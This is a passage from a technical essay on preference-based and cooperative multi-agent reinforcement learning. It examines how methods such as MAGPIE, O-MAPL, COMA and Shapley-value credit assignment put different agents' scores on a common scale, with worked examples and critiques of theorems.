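The results are consistent with same-agent labels working on mixed teams, but they don't show how much the labels contribute, because Kou and colleagues didn't test AMADPO without them and, to make the comparison fair, also gave them to the rival methods that fit reward models. The labels were unusually reliable because the labeling script had access to which policy controlled each agent and always marked the better policy as preferred. A person watching a short segment might choose the worse policy if the better one happened to perform badly in that segment.

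Some of the numbers also look like copying mistakes. The paper tests removing the reversed weights and, separately, using a different measure of distance. The two tests have the same four average returns, to two decimal places, but with the two MMM2 values swapped. In the main results, a simple imitation method has identical scores on two maps. Small differences in these tables are therefore weak evidence.

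### Good boats and poor boats

The labels in Kim and colleagues' study of unmanned boats compare different boats, although their name, "agent-level feedback", suggests comparing each boat with itself. The three categories of feedback cover a single boat's behaviour, such as whether it stays inside a boundary (intra-agent feedback), interactions between boats, and the team's wider tactics. These categories only help the labeller organise observations, so even intra-agent labels compare different boats.

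Fine-tuning on these labels helped modestly. The existing policy defended the island in 85.3% of episodes. The table shows how often the boats satisfied each rule before and after fine-tuning, and how often they defended the island afterward.

| Rule | Satisfied before | Satisfied after | Island defended after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay inside the circle | 67.7% | 72.4% | 84.7% |
| Don't cross paths | 38.6% | 45.0% | 89.5% |
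| One defender per intruder | 51.6% | 59.9% | 88.7% |

The boats obeyed each rule more often without defending the island noticeably worse. This depended on keeping the original reward. When Kim and colleagues gave the learned score a weight of 25 or more, the success rate fell to zero for the two rules they report. The reward model was fairly robust to wrong labels. Its accuracy was still between 91% and 99% when 10% of the labels were deliberately wrong.

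These results don't show that the finer labels produce better policies than team-level ones. Kim and colleagues left team-level labels out of the fine-tuning stage because those labels had performed poorly in the reward model. Each reward model needed data from 10,000 episodes, or 50,000 marks for five boats. At five seconds per mark, a person would need almost 70 hours to make them all.

The loss could use the same marks to compare each agent with itself. If boat 3 is marked good in one episode and poor in another, the loss can pair those two episodes instead of pairing boat 3 with boat 4. This would suit a fleet of scouts and tugs, provided the labeller marks each boat by the standard for its own job. It would also use episodes in which every boat gets the same mark, which Kim and colleagues' loss ignores. Nobody seems to have tried this on their data.

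### Recordings in which only one agent changes

*Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which Mu and colleagues' introduction groups with DPM, does not in fact compare different agents. For two complete runs of a game, $\tau$ and $\tau'$, each player $i$ has a separate label $y_i$, with

$$P(y_i = 1) = \sigma\Big(\sum_h r_i(s_h, A_h) - \sum_h r_i(s'_h, A'_h)\Big).$$

Both sums use player $i$'s own reward, so this is a same-agent comparison. The label records which run was better *for* player $i$, which may not be the run in which the player did its job better. If the player contributed little to a run but its partner played well enough for them to win, the label could still favor that run.

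The paper's main contribution concerns what the recordings must contain. It proves that recordings of a Nash equilibrium alone are not enough to find one, even with unlimited labels. The proof uses two games in which the first player chooses a row of the payoff table and tries to raise the payoff, while the second chooses a column and tries to lower it.

| | Game 1: $a_1$ | Game 1: $a_2$ | Game 2: $a_1$ | Game 2: $a_2$ |
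|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b_1$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $b_2$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In game 1, the equilibrium is $(a_1, b_1)$. The first player would get 0 instead of 0.5 by switching to $b_2$, and the second would raise the payoff to 1 by switching to $a_2$. In game 2, the equilibrium is $(a_2, b_2)$ for a similar reason. Suppose the recordings contain only these two combinations. Both have a payoff of 0.5 in both games, so every label is random and the data can't distinguish the games. A recording in which only one player switched would show which game it was.

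The paper also proves that an equilibrium is learnable if the recordings cover every change that one agent could make while the others keep to their equilibrium policies. Covering every combination of changes would take far more data. With ten agents and five possible policies per agent, there are 40 ways for a single agent to change its policy, but nearly ten million combinations of policies.

The negative result doesn't carry over directly to a team with a shared reward. Such a team can be treated as a single decision-maker that chooses a joint action, and according to the paper, recordings of the best policy are enough in theory for a single agent. But the experiments suggest that one-agent changes can help cooperative teams in practice. The researchers trained policies on four mixtures of recordings, with labels simulated from the true returns. Two of the tasks were Overcooked, in which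 two cooks share a kitchen, and a version of Simple-Reference.

| Recordings | Return in Overcooked | Return in Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Expert teams only | 3.4 | −29.0 |
| ¾ expert teams, ¼ random teams | 35.3 | −18.8 |
| ½ expert teams, ¼ teams with one weaker agent, ¼ random teams | 221.8 | −18.8 |
| Equal parts of expert teams, partly trained teams, teams with one weaker agent and random teams | 238.9 | −18.9 |

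In Overcooked, replacing some of the expert recordings with recordings of one weaker cook raised the average return from 35 to 222, though the results varied a lot between runs. With a second learning algorithm, the average return rose from 50 to 215. With a third, it was 0 for either mixture and only 17 for the most varied one. In Reference, adding random teams was enough, and in Simple-Spread the mixture hardly mattered. The benefit therefore depends on the task and the learning algorithm.

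One-agent changes also make same-agent labels easier to get right. Suppose the medic heals ten wounds in one recording and two in another. If the attacker charged into enemy fire in the first and stayed behind cover in the second, the medic may have worked equally well in both. A labeller has to account for the attacker's behaviour, and may fail to. If both recordings start from the same situation and only the medic's policy changes, the difference in healing is due to the medic or to chance, and averaging over repeated runs reduces the effect of chance.

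Theorem 1's procedure makes this kind of comparison, but MAGPIE's training loop does not. The loop draws segments from stored experience, and the starting situation and every agent's policy may differ between segments. Random exploration provides some changes to a single agent. Late in training, each agent acts at random 5% of the time, so in a team of three, exactly one agent does so on 13.5% of steps and two or more do so on 0.7%. A researcher with a simulator could do better by restarting from a saved state and changing one agent at a time. This is impossible with fixed recordings, so whoever collects the data has to include teams with one weaker agent.

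## Putting the agents' separate scores on one scale

With separate reward models, the labeller doesn't have to compare the medic with the attacker, but a team can follow only one plan at a time. If one plan suits the attacker and another suits the medic, the training program has to weigh the two agents' scores against each other. MAGPIE does this by adding the scores.

Suppose a team of two can choose between plans X and Y:

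| | Agent 1's score | Agent 2's score | Sum | Sum with agent 2's scores tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Plan Y | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Plan X has the higher sum of the two agents' scores. Tripling agent 2's scores changes none of agent 2's rankings, but it gives Y the higher sum. So we can't determine which plan the team should follow from rankings of each agent's own behaviour alone. We also need to know how many points of agent 1's score are worth one point of agent 2's. The zero points of the scores don't matter here, because adding a constant to agent 2's scores raises the sums for X and Y equally.

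The exchange rate between agents' scores also doesn't matter if one plan is best for every agent. In the speaker-listener task, the speaker can signal correctly while the listener follows the signal, so any positive weights lead to the same behaviour. The weights can matter in the phone factory because one stage's output can become the next stage's overflow.

### Where the unit comes from

The Bradley-Terry model gives each agent's scores a unit. If plan Y is 0.6 points better for agent 2, the model predicts that agent 2's labeller will prefer Y 65% of the time. If Y is 1.8 points better, the model predicts 86%. Tripled scores would therefore fit a labeller who chooses more consistently.

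Let $v$ be how good a labeller considers each plan, and let $T$ measure how erratic the labeller's answers are:

$$P(Y \succ X) = \sigma\left(\frac{v_Y - v_X}{T}\right).$$

The labels determine only the ratio $v/T$. If a colleague with the same opinions but a third of the noise replaces the labeller, the learned scores triple. The team then switches from X to Y only because the noise has changed.

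When one labeller judges one role, consistency is a reasonable measure of how much is at stake, because people answer more consistently when the difference is larger. Across roles, consistency also depends on how easy the work is to judge. The speaker's labeller will seldom make a mistake, because a signal is either right or wrong, while the listener's labeller may struggle to compare two slightly crooked paths. The speaker's scores will then be larger even if the listener's errors hurt the team more.

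Perfectly consistent labels don't determine a unit for the scores. If a reward model fits every label, doubling all its scores always reduces the penalty. A score difference of 2 in the right direction leaves a penalty of 0.13 per label, a difference of 4 leaves 0.02, and a difference of 8 leaves 0.0003. The scores therefore keep growing until training stops, and their final size depends on factors such as the learning rate and the number of updates.

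Mu and colleagues used labels of this kind, since their scripts always marked the segment with the higher hand-made score as preferred. Their reward models all had the same size, learning rate and number of labels per round. These shared settings may have kept the agents' units similar, but they don't reflect how much each agent matters to the team.

### The assumptions behind MAGPIE's sum

MAGPIE's Assumption 6 is that the true team reward is some smooth function of the agents' true individual rewards,

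$$r = F(r_1, \dots, r_n).$$

Mu and colleagues argue that $F$ should increase with each agent's reward. Because $F$ is hard to estimate, they replace it with the unweighted sum of the rewards, which they say "preserves all theoretical properties". Both this sum and $r_1 + 3r_2$ increase with each agent's reward, but they favour different plans in the example.

An increasing $F$ also does not guarantee Lemma 1's claim that an agent's improvement helps the team. If a change in the factory raises the mounting agent's score by 1 point and lowers the assembly agent's by 2, the sum falls. Assumption 7 rules this out by requiring that whenever an agent's labeller approves a change, the agent's gain exceeds any combined loss to the others. Mu and colleagues consider this reasonable for cooperative teams because a labeller who values collaboration is unlikely to approve a change that seriously harms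 teammates.

With these assumptions, Theorem 2 concerns reward models that are perfectly aligned with the labels. It concludes that any set of policies that maximises the sum of the learned scores is a Nash equilibrium for the true team reward. The proof supposes that some agent could still raise the team return by changing its policy:

1. By Assumption 4, the agent's labeller would approve the change.
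2. The agent's own score would therefore rise.
3. By Assumption 7, the sum of all the scores would rise too.
4. The original policies therefore did not maximise the sum, which is a contradiction.

The argument works only if the learned scores have the right units. Suppose agent 1 alone decides between plans X and Y, and the true team reward is the sum of the original scores. Switching from Y to X raises agent 1's score by 1 and lowers agent 2's by only 0.6, so Assumption 7 holds. Suppose also that agent 2's learned scores are three times too large. They still match every label, so they are perfectly aligned in the theorem's sense. The learned sum is 1 for X and 1.8 for Y, so training selects Y. But agent 1 could raise the true reward from 0.6 to 1 by switching to X, so Y is not an equilibrium.

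Theorem 2 is false as stated. Its proof assumes that the learned scores equal the true ones, but agreement with the labels guarantees only that they have the same order. The theorem holds if the scores are equal, or if every agent's learned scores differ from the true ones by the same factor.

### From Theorem 3 to Theorem 4

Theorem 3 says how much an agent's labels can reveal. With unlimited labels that cover all the relevant behaviour, agent $i$'s learned reward approaches

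$$\alpha_i r_i + \beta_i, \qquad \alpha_i > 0.$$

Each agent's model trains on its own labels, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the $\alpha_i$ are equal. Theorem 4 still uses one $\alpha$ and one $\beta$ for all the agents, and Mu and colleagues don't explain why.

Using one $\beta$ for all agents is harmless as long as behaviour cannot change the length of the episode, because different shifts would add up to the same constant at every step and leave the best policy unchanged. Theorem 3 does not justify using one $\alpha$, however, since $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 3$ satisfy it and reproduce the example in which training selects the wrong plan.

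The gap can be closed, but only if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the true rewards $r_i$, as the proof of Theorem 3 assumes. This assumption fixes the scale of the scores, because tripled scores would predict a rate of 86% where the labeller's actual rate is 65%. Every $\alpha_i$ must therefore be 1, which is more than Theorem 3 claims, and Theorem 4 may then use a common scale.

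However, each $r_i$ now has a unit set by its labeller's consistency. Theorem 4 measures success against the sum of these $r_i$, so a careful labeller still gets more weight than a careless one. Theorem 4 doesn't address whether that sum matches what the team needs. The repair also doesn't cover the experiments, since labels from a script that never errs don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

Even with the right units, the guarantee is loose. If each learned reward is within $\epsilon_r$ of its target at every step, Theorem 4 says that no agent can gain more than

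$$\epsilon = \frac{2n\,\epsilon_r}{1-\gamma}$$

by changing its policy. With three agents, $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of 0.01 per step, this is 6 points. If the summed reward never exceeds 1 per step, the highest possible return is 100, so 6 points is a tolerable worst case. Since $\epsilon_r$ shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, reducing the bound to 0.6 would take a hundred times as many.

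### The extra penalty and the ablations

MAGPIE's extra penalty, $L_{\text{reg}}$, applies when an agent's preferred segment has a lower total score than the rejected one. It doesn't correct a wrong exchange rate between the agents' scores. Agent 1's labeller prefers X and agent 2's prefers Y, so one of their labels incurs a penalty unless the two plans have equal totals. Agent 2's label incurs 0.4 with the original scores, while tripling agent 2's scores removes that penalty but makes agent 1's label incur 0.8. The totals are equal only if agent 2's scores are multiplied by about 1.67.

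So when agents conflict, the penalty pushes the plans towards a tie, regardless of their value to the team. The effect is weak because the penalty's weight is only 0.02.

QMIX, which trains MAGPIE's policies, doesn't correct the exchange rate either, because it learns to predict the summed reward it receives. If agent 2's part of the reward is three times too large, QMIX learns to predict the inflated sum.

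Mu and colleagues tested the sum by replacing it with a product on Simple-Spread. The product did worse, and they conclude that the combined score must increase whenever any agent's score does. A product of learned rewards lacks this property when scores can be negative, as the Bradley-Terry formula allows. If two agents score −1 and −2, the product is 2, and raising the first score to −0.5 lowers the product to 1. The result is therefore evidence against multiplying scores whose zero point is arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the sum's equal weights are right.

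Simple-Spread is also the task least likely to reveal a problem, because its agents are identical and their labellers follow the same rule. A better test would be to multiply one agent's learned scores by 3 in the phone factory and train the team again. If the return barely changed, the relative scale of the agents' scores would matter little there. Mu and colleagues report no such test.

### The same problem in social choice

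Economists and philosophers met this problem when they tried to add up the welfare of different people. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a society's preferences must follow a weighted sum of its members' utilities if two conditions hold. The society and its members must all choose consistently between gambles, in the sense of expected-utility theory, and the society must be indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. The theorem doesn't determine the weights unless we can already compare one person's utility with another's. It may justify using a weighted sum of the agents' scores for a team, but equal weights need a separate argument.

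Amartya Sen, in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), analysed which comparisons between people each rule requires. Maximising the sum requires comparable units but not comparable levels, because we only need to know whether one person's gain exceeds another's loss. Choosing the plan whose worst-off member does best requires comparable levels instead. In the example, both plans leave one agent at 0, so they tie under this second rule. Adding 0.1 to all of agent 2's scores makes X better, while adding 0.1 to all of agent 1's makes Y better.

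Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no rule can turn individual rankings into a collective ranking while meeting a few modest conditions, such as respecting unanimity and having no dictator. Sen also showed that knowing the strength of each person's preferences doesn't remove this impossibility if we can't compare those strengths between people. Collecting more same-agent labels has the same limitation, because they don't let us compare scores between agents.

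Philosophers disagree about whether there is any fact about how one person's pleasure compares with another's. Agents on a team are easier to compare because they share an aim. The value of a medic's healed wound relative to an attacker's kill depends on how much each adds to the team return, though this is hard to measure.

### Rescaling scores to a common range

A simple remedy is to rescale each agent's scores so that its worst behaviour gets 0 and its best gets 1. Tripling agent 2's scores then has no effect, because the rescaling undoes it. In the example, X scores 1 and 0 and Y scores 0 and 1, so the plans tie.

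Rescaling removes the influence of the labeller's consistency, but it assumes that every agent's full range matters equally to the team. The small and large robots from an earlier example show why this is a poor assumption. The small one can deliver at most 2 loads and the large one 10, so after rescaling, each load is worth half a point if the small robot delivers it and a tenth of a point if the large one does. The team would then give up four of the large robot's loads to save one of the small robot's.

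The range also depends on which behaviour the recordings include. Adding a recording in which the medic heals its enemies lowers the medic's worst score, which shrinks the differences between its ordinary performances on the common scale.

### Multiplying scores instead of adding them

Another remedy is John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution. It chooses the option with the largest product of the parties' gains over what each would get without an agreement. Tripling one party's gains triples every product, so the choice stays the same.

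Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, analyse the Nash product for several groups of people whose conflicting preferences must guide a single policy, such as that of a language model. They learn a separate reward for each group and choose the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\left(\prod_{m=1}^{M} V_m(\pi)\right)^{1/M},$$

where $V_m(\pi)$ is the policy's expected value to group $m$. In their example, one half of a population gives options A, B and C the values 1, 0.5 and 0, while the other half gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. All three options have the same average, and pooled comparisons between any two of them split evenly. The product is 0 for A and C and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for B, so the compromise wins, with or without the root.

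Their method also allows for uncertainty in the learned rewards by rating each policy at the lowest product still plausible given the labels. This makes it less likely to choose policies that look good only because there is little evidence about them. Zhong, Gao and colleagues prove that the resulting loss shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels per group, provided the labels cover the behaviour of the best policy. They also assume that the groups' rewards depend on a few shared features, so data from one group can improve the reward estimates for the others without merging their preferences.

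The product of the agents' scores depends on where zero is set, and Bradley-Terry labels don't determine that. Zhong, Gao and colleagues add a constant to every reward, large enough to keep all values positive, and acknowledge that different constants can lead to different policies. Suppose plan X scores 1 and 0, and a third plan scores 0.4 and 0.5. Adding 1 to every score gives products of 2 for X and 2.1 for the third plan, so the third plan is chosen. Adding 3 gives 12 for X and 11.9 for the third plan, so X is chosen.

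Adding a large constant also brings back the scale problem. If we add 10 to the original scores, X has a product of 110 and Y a product of 106. If we triple agent 2's scores before adding 10, Y's product becomes 118 and Y ranks above X. Rescaling an agent's scores leaves the ranking by product unchanged only if the zero point is a real outcome whose score is rescaled along with the others.

For a team of agents, one possible baseline is the score each agent gets for acting at random. A researcher could score random behaviour with each agent's reward model and subtract the average from that agent's other scores. But an agent that does worse than random would then have a negative gain, which makes the product of the agents' gains meaningless.

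A deeper objection to using the Nash product for teams is that it is zero for any plan in which one agent gains nothing. This makes sense for people, who each have a claim on the result, but robots have no such claim. If a team of three robots works fastest with one parked out of the way, the product of their individual gains would be lower for that plan than for one that keeps all three slightly busy.

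### Exchange rates from team-level labels

A team-level label already weighs the agents against each other, because the labeller judges what they achieved together. Suppose that same-agent labels have given agent $i$ a score $R_i$ for each recording. The chance that a labeller prefers recording A to recording B for the whole team could then be

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\sum_i w_i \big[R_i(A) - R_i(B)\big]\right),$$

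where the weights $w_i$ are the exchange rates. Take a recording in which both agents score 0. If the labeller prefers plan X to it 73% of the time, agent 1's weight is 1. If the labeller prefers Y to it 86% of the time, then $0.6\,w_2 = 1.8$ and agent 2's weight is 3. The weighted sum favours Y and predicts that the labeller will prefer it to X 69% of the time. Comparing X with Y directly would then test whether fixed weights are adequate.

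This takes few labels because there is only one weight per agent to learn. About 510 labels for the first comparison and 250 for the second would give each weight a standard error of roughly 10%. At five seconds per label, the labeling would take just over an hour. AMADPO's predictor, which learns from both kinds of label, may learn exchange rates similarly, though its labels don't determine constant offsets between agents.

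The drawback is that someone must judge the whole team, which same-agent labels were meant to avoid. Mu and colleagues expect this to overload people and produce errors, for example in online battle games, where an evaluator has to assess attackers, defenders and supporters all at once. If they are right, five seconds per label is an optimistic estimate. Still, asking for a few hundred such judgements is easier than relying on them for everything.

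### Learned weights for agents and time steps

MAPT, the method from *Decoding Global Preferences*, learns everything from team-level labels. It builds on *Preference Transformer* (2023), a method for a single agent, which calculates a segment's score as a weighted sum,

$$\sum_t w_t \, \hat r_t.$$

The reward $\hat r_t$ depends on what has happened up to step $t$, while the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole segment, so later events can increase a step's weight. For instance, the medic's walk towards a wounded teammate could be weighted more heavily because of the rescue a few seconds later.

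MAPT extends this to teams, and we can picture the team's score as

$$\sum_t \sum_i w_{t,i}\, \hat r_{t,i},$$

where each agent has its own reward and weight at each step. The exchange rate between healing and shooting can then vary with the situation, which is realistic, since healing is worth more when the attacker is badly hurt.

The team-level labels constrain only the products $w_{t,i}\,\hat r_{t,i}$, so doubling an agent's weights and halving its rewards leaves every prediction unchanged. A large weight is therefore evidence that an agent was important only if something else fixes the size of the rewards.

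*Decoding Global Preferences* reports that performance improved substantially on cooperative tasks and that the learned rewards closely resembled those designed by experts. This conflicts with Kou and colleagues' finding that reconstruction failed in one StarCraft battle. The difference may come from the tasks or data, but it is reason enough to check the learned rewards before relying on them for credit assignment.

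### O-MAPL's mixing network

O-MAPL also uses only team-level labels, but it learns values instead of rewards. An agent's value function $q_i$ estimates how good an action is once its future consequences are included. A mixing network combines these estimates into a value for the team,

$$Q_{\text{tot}} = \sum_i w_i\, q_i(o_i, a_i) + b,$$

with non-negative weights, so a higher estimate for one agent never lowers the team's. A second network calculates the weights from all the agents' observations and actions, which lets them change during a battle. The reward implied by the team's values goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, and training adjusts both the agents' values and the weights to fit the labels.

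Bui and colleagues keep the combination linear so that the training objective, as a function of the agents' values, has no local peaks below its global maximum. They prove that a linear combination ensures this property and that a two-layer mixing network loses it.

Each agent then learns by imitating its recorded actions, with more weight on moments when the team chose well. With $V_{\text{tot}}$ as the team's expected value before it acts, the weight is

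$$e^{(Q_{\text{tot}} - V_{\text{tot}})/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ controls how selective the imitation is. The weight is the same for every agent, so this step never compares one agent's score with another's. It might seem to reward a medic that wandered off while the attacker played brilliantly. But if the recorded agents acted independently, the attacker's good and bad moments average out over many recordings. Bui and colleagues prove that each agent then favours actions for which $w_i q_i$ is high.

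The table compares the results of O-MAPL and IPL-VDN, a version that adds the agents' values with equal weights, on 19 StarCraft tasks. Fifteen of the tasks are from SMACv2, a newer version of the StarCraft benchmark that varies the mix of units in each team.

| Source of the labels | Tasks where learned weights won more battles | Ties | Tasks where equal weights won more | Average difference in win rate |
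|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the policies that produced the data | 16 | 1 | 2 | 2.6 points |
| GPT-4o | 17 | 1 | 1 | 2.9 points |

The reported spreads, mostly around 20 points, are far larger than the differences on individual tasks, but those differences consistently favor learned weights. Learned weights also did better on three tasks in which the agents control different joints of a simulated robot. The return rose by 32% for a hopping robot and by about 2% for the other two.

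IPL-VDN doesn't have MAGPIE's problem, because its values come from team-level labels. If the medic's work deserves triple weight, training can make the medic's values three times larger, even with equal weights. The mixing network adds weights that change with the situation. The experiment therefore suggests that a changing exchange rate is slightly better than a fixed one when both come from team-level labels. It doesn't prove that equal weights give the wrong exchange rate, or show what happens when the units come from separate labellers.

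Bui and colleagues used 2,000 labelled pairs for each StarCraft task and 1,000 for each robot task, and avoided the burden of having people label them. O-MAPL won more often with GPT-4o's labels than with labels based on the quality of the data on 18 of the 19 StarCraft tasks, possibly because the quality-based labels always rank the better policy's recording higher, even if that policy happened to play badly. GPT-4o apparently judged whole teams of up to 20 units well enough for its labels to be useful.

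This weakens the objection that team-level judgements are too demanding, at least for a language model with a detailed description of the battle. But a person taking 30 seconds per pair would need nearly 17 hours for one task.

*Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also splits a team-level judgement into parts. Its network produces a team reward, which trains the central value estimate, and local rewards, which train the agents' policies. Since both come from the same decomposition, the local rewards should already be in the same units as the team reward.

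### Separate objective weights for each agent

Some recent methods learn exchange rates by trial and error in tasks with several objectives, such as speed, safety and energy use, each with a numerical reward. The usual approach gives all agents the same weights on the objectives. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this can cause conflicts. For example, two self-driving cars at a junction may collide if they both put speed first, and will both wait if they put safety first.

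Their method, PCMA, gives each agent a planner that chooses its weights from what it observes. Agent $i$ then tries to maximise

$$J_{\text{team}} + p_i \cdot J_i,$$

where $J_{\text{team}}$ is the team return, $J_i$ lists the agent's returns on the separate objectives, and $p_i$ holds its weights, which add up to 1. The planner itself learns from the team's reward, so an agent's emphasis on speed grows if that helps the team. A further term in the planner's objective encourages the agents to choose different weights.

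Different weights help when each agent favours the objective through which it can improve the team return. Suppose a step by agent 1 towards speed improves the team return by 1 unit and a step towards safety has no effect, while the reverse holds for agent 2. If both agents put half their weight on each objective, the combined improvement is $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$. If agent 1 puts all its weight on speed and agent 2 puts all its weight on safety, the improvement is 2. If they swap objectives, it is 0.

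The theorem supporting PCMA assumes that the agents' weights differ in the direction that helps the team. The term that encourages variety doesn't ensure this, since it rewards helpful and unhelpful specialisation equally, so the planner has to learn the right kind from the team's reward. The planner can shift an agent's emphasis between objectives, but it cannot turn them all down if they all harm the team, because the agent's weights must add up to 1. Wang, Guo and colleagues report better performance and coordination in several simulated tasks, including a traffic scenario.

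MIRL, the method from *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, starts from weights that someone has chosen for the team, such as 80% for the task and 20% for saving energy. Each agent also has its own weights. MIRL updates the agents' policies using their own weights, runs the team again, and uses the team's weights to check whether the update helped. It then adjusts each agent's weights accordingly. An agent may end up with almost all its weight on the task if a teammate is better placed to save energy.

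The gains from this were small. The researchers compared MIRL with MO-COMA, which estimates each agent's contribution to each objective in the same way but doesn't learn separate weights. They measured hypervolume, which is larger when a method offers better trade-offs between the objectives. On four tasks, the better version of MIRL raised hypervolume by between 0.4% and 1.6%, which was similar to or smaller than the variation between runs. The tasks had only two or three agents and two objectives, so there may have been little to gain from dividing up the objectives.

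Both methods also need rewards that preference labels were supposed to make unnecessary. PCMA needs a team reward to train its planner, and MIRL needs a reward for each objective as well as the team's weights. A reward model fitted to team-level labels could supply PCMA's team reward, but then the labellers would again have to judge the whole team.

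## Measuring an agent by replacing it in the team

If the team return is measurable, healing and shooting can be compared by their effect on it. A researcher can replace the medic, keep the attacker, and measure how many points the team loses, then replace the attacker instead. Both results are in points, so the researcher doesn't have to decide how many kills a healed wound is worth.

Let $J(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$ be the expected team return when agent $i$ follows policy $\pi_i$ and its teammates follow $\pi_{-i}$. If $\pi_i'$ is the stand-in for agent $i$, the measure is

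$$\Delta_i = J(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - J(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}).$$

The result depends heavily on what replaces the agent. The swap test uses a teammate's policy. Other methods use an inactive agent, the agent's own typical behaviour or the best known policy for the role, and these choices measure different things.

### Difference rewards

The oldest of these methods trains each agent on the difference it makes. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits the idea to David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, among others, and defines an agent's difference reward as the team's reward minus what the team would have received without that agent. In practice a default action $c_i$ usually takes the agent's place:

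$$D_i = r(s, A) - r\big(s, (A_{-i}, c_i)\big),$$

where $A_{-i}$ holds the teammates' actions. The second term doesn't depend on what agent $i$ did, so an action that raises $D_i$ by a point also raises the team's reward by a point.

In the earlier example, the armed medic's team earns 10 over the skirmish if the medic heals and 5 if it fires. If the medic does nothing, the attacker dies after four kills and the team earns 4. With doing nothing as the default, healing is worth 6 and firing 1. With firing as the default, healing is worth 5 and firing 0. The default changes the size of the medic's measured contribution, but healing leads by 5 either way, so this medic learns to heal, whereas the labeller's rankings taught it to fire.

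These figures come from replacing the medic's behaviour for the whole skirmish. If a training program instead applies the formula one step at a time, using only the reward at that step, the medic wrongly learns to fire rather than heal. Healing doesn't change how many enemies fall in the same step, so its difference reward is 0. The attacker is still alive and shooting later, but replacing the medic's action at that later step wouldn't undo the earlier healing, so the difference is 0 again. Firing earns 1 for the medic's single kill, so it scores higher than healing.

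The version in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) accounts for later effects. It subtracts the result that would remain if everything the agent's action affects were set to zero, roughly as if the agent at that moment "had never existed".

Rewarding every agent with the team return itself works badly in large teams, as Tumer and Wolpert explain in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*. Suppose the return is the sum of 100 agents' outputs, each of which varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. If one agent improves its output by 1 point, the change is hard to detect because the sum of the other 99 outputs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{99} \approx 10$ points. Subtracting the return the team would get with a stand-in for that agent removes this variation, because both returns include the same 99 outputs.

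Tumer and Wolpert compare two stand-ins. One is a fixed action, as above. The other is an average over the actions the agent could have taken, which they call the "aristocrat utility":

$$AU_i = G(A) - \mathbb{E}_{a_i'}\big[G(A_{-i}, a_i')\big],$$

where $G$ is the team's result. They tested both on a set of faulty measuring devices, with one agent per device deciding whether to include it. The aim was to find a subset whose errors cancel out. With 100 devices, agents that received the overall result as their reward had trouble learning, a simple search did better, and agents trained on the aristocrat utility did best. With 1,000 devices, the gap between the last two reached a factor of twenty. All the agents had the same two choices, so the experiment supports the argument about noise but says little about teams with unlike roles.

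### COMA's counterfactual baseline

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, point out two practical problems with difference rewards. Every agent needs its own extra simulation, and a sensible default action can be hard to choose. Their method, COMA, trains a central network called a critic to predict the team return $Q(s, A)$ that will follow from a joint action. It then compares the agent's action with the average over the agent's own policy:

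$$A_i(s, A) = Q(s, A) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q\big(s, (A_{-i}, a_i')\big),$$

where $h_i$ is what the agent has observed and done so far. Because $Q$ predicts future reward, healing gets credit for the kills that it makes possible later.

Suppose the critic predicts a return of 8 if the medic heals now, 6 if it fires and 5 if it does nothing. The medic currently heals 50% of the time, fires 30% of the time and does nothing 20% of the time. The average predicted return is $0.5 \times 8 + 0.3 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 5 = 6.8$. Subtracting this from each prediction gives healing a score of 1.2, firing −0.8 and doing nothing −1.8. Training then makes healing more likely and the other two actions less likely.

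For any policy, the scores average to zero when weighted by that policy (here, $0.6 - 0.24 - 0.36 = 0$). An excellent medic and a hopeless one both average zero, as does every attacker, so COMA can't show which agent contributes more. Like MAGPIE, COMA compares each agent with itself, but it measures in points of team return, so different agents' scores share a unit and need no conversion.

COMA depends on its critic to predict returns for actions the agent did not take. If the medic has almost never healed, the prediction for healing may be poor. The calculation takes little compute because the critic takes the teammates' actions as input and gives one prediction for each of the agent's own actions. With five agents and ten actions each, the critic needs 10 outputs per agent instead of 100,000 for all the joint actions. In StarCraft battles, COMA clearly outperformed other methods of its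 type, and its best agents were competitive with controllers that had access to the full state.

### The Shapley value

Measuring agents by removing them one at a time can count the same points twice. Suppose the attacker alone scores 4 points, the medic alone scores 0, and together they score 10. Removing the attacker lowers the score by 10, and removing the medic lowers it by 6. These drops add up to 16, more than the team scored, because the 6 points that require both agents are counted once for each.

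The Shapley value avoids this by averaging over the orders in which the agents could join. If the attacker joins first it adds 4, and if it joins second it adds 10, so its value is 7. The medic adds 0 or 6, so its value is 3. For a team $N$ of $n$ agents, with $v(C)$ as the return of a group $C$, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n - |C| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big].$$

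As *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, this is the only division with four properties:

- The shares add up to the team's return.
- Agents that make equal contributions get equal shares.
- An agent that never adds anything gets nothing.
- The shares for two games added together are the sums of the shares for each.

These properties determine each agent's share of the 10 points in the example. We can split the points into 4 that the attacker earns alone and 6 that require both agents. The medic adds nothing to the 4, so the attacker gets all of them. Neither agent can earn any of the 6 alone, so each gets 3. The attacker's total is 7 and the medic's is 3.

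Splitting the 6 joint points evenly is a convention about fairness, and the four returns give no evidence that the medic produced half of them.

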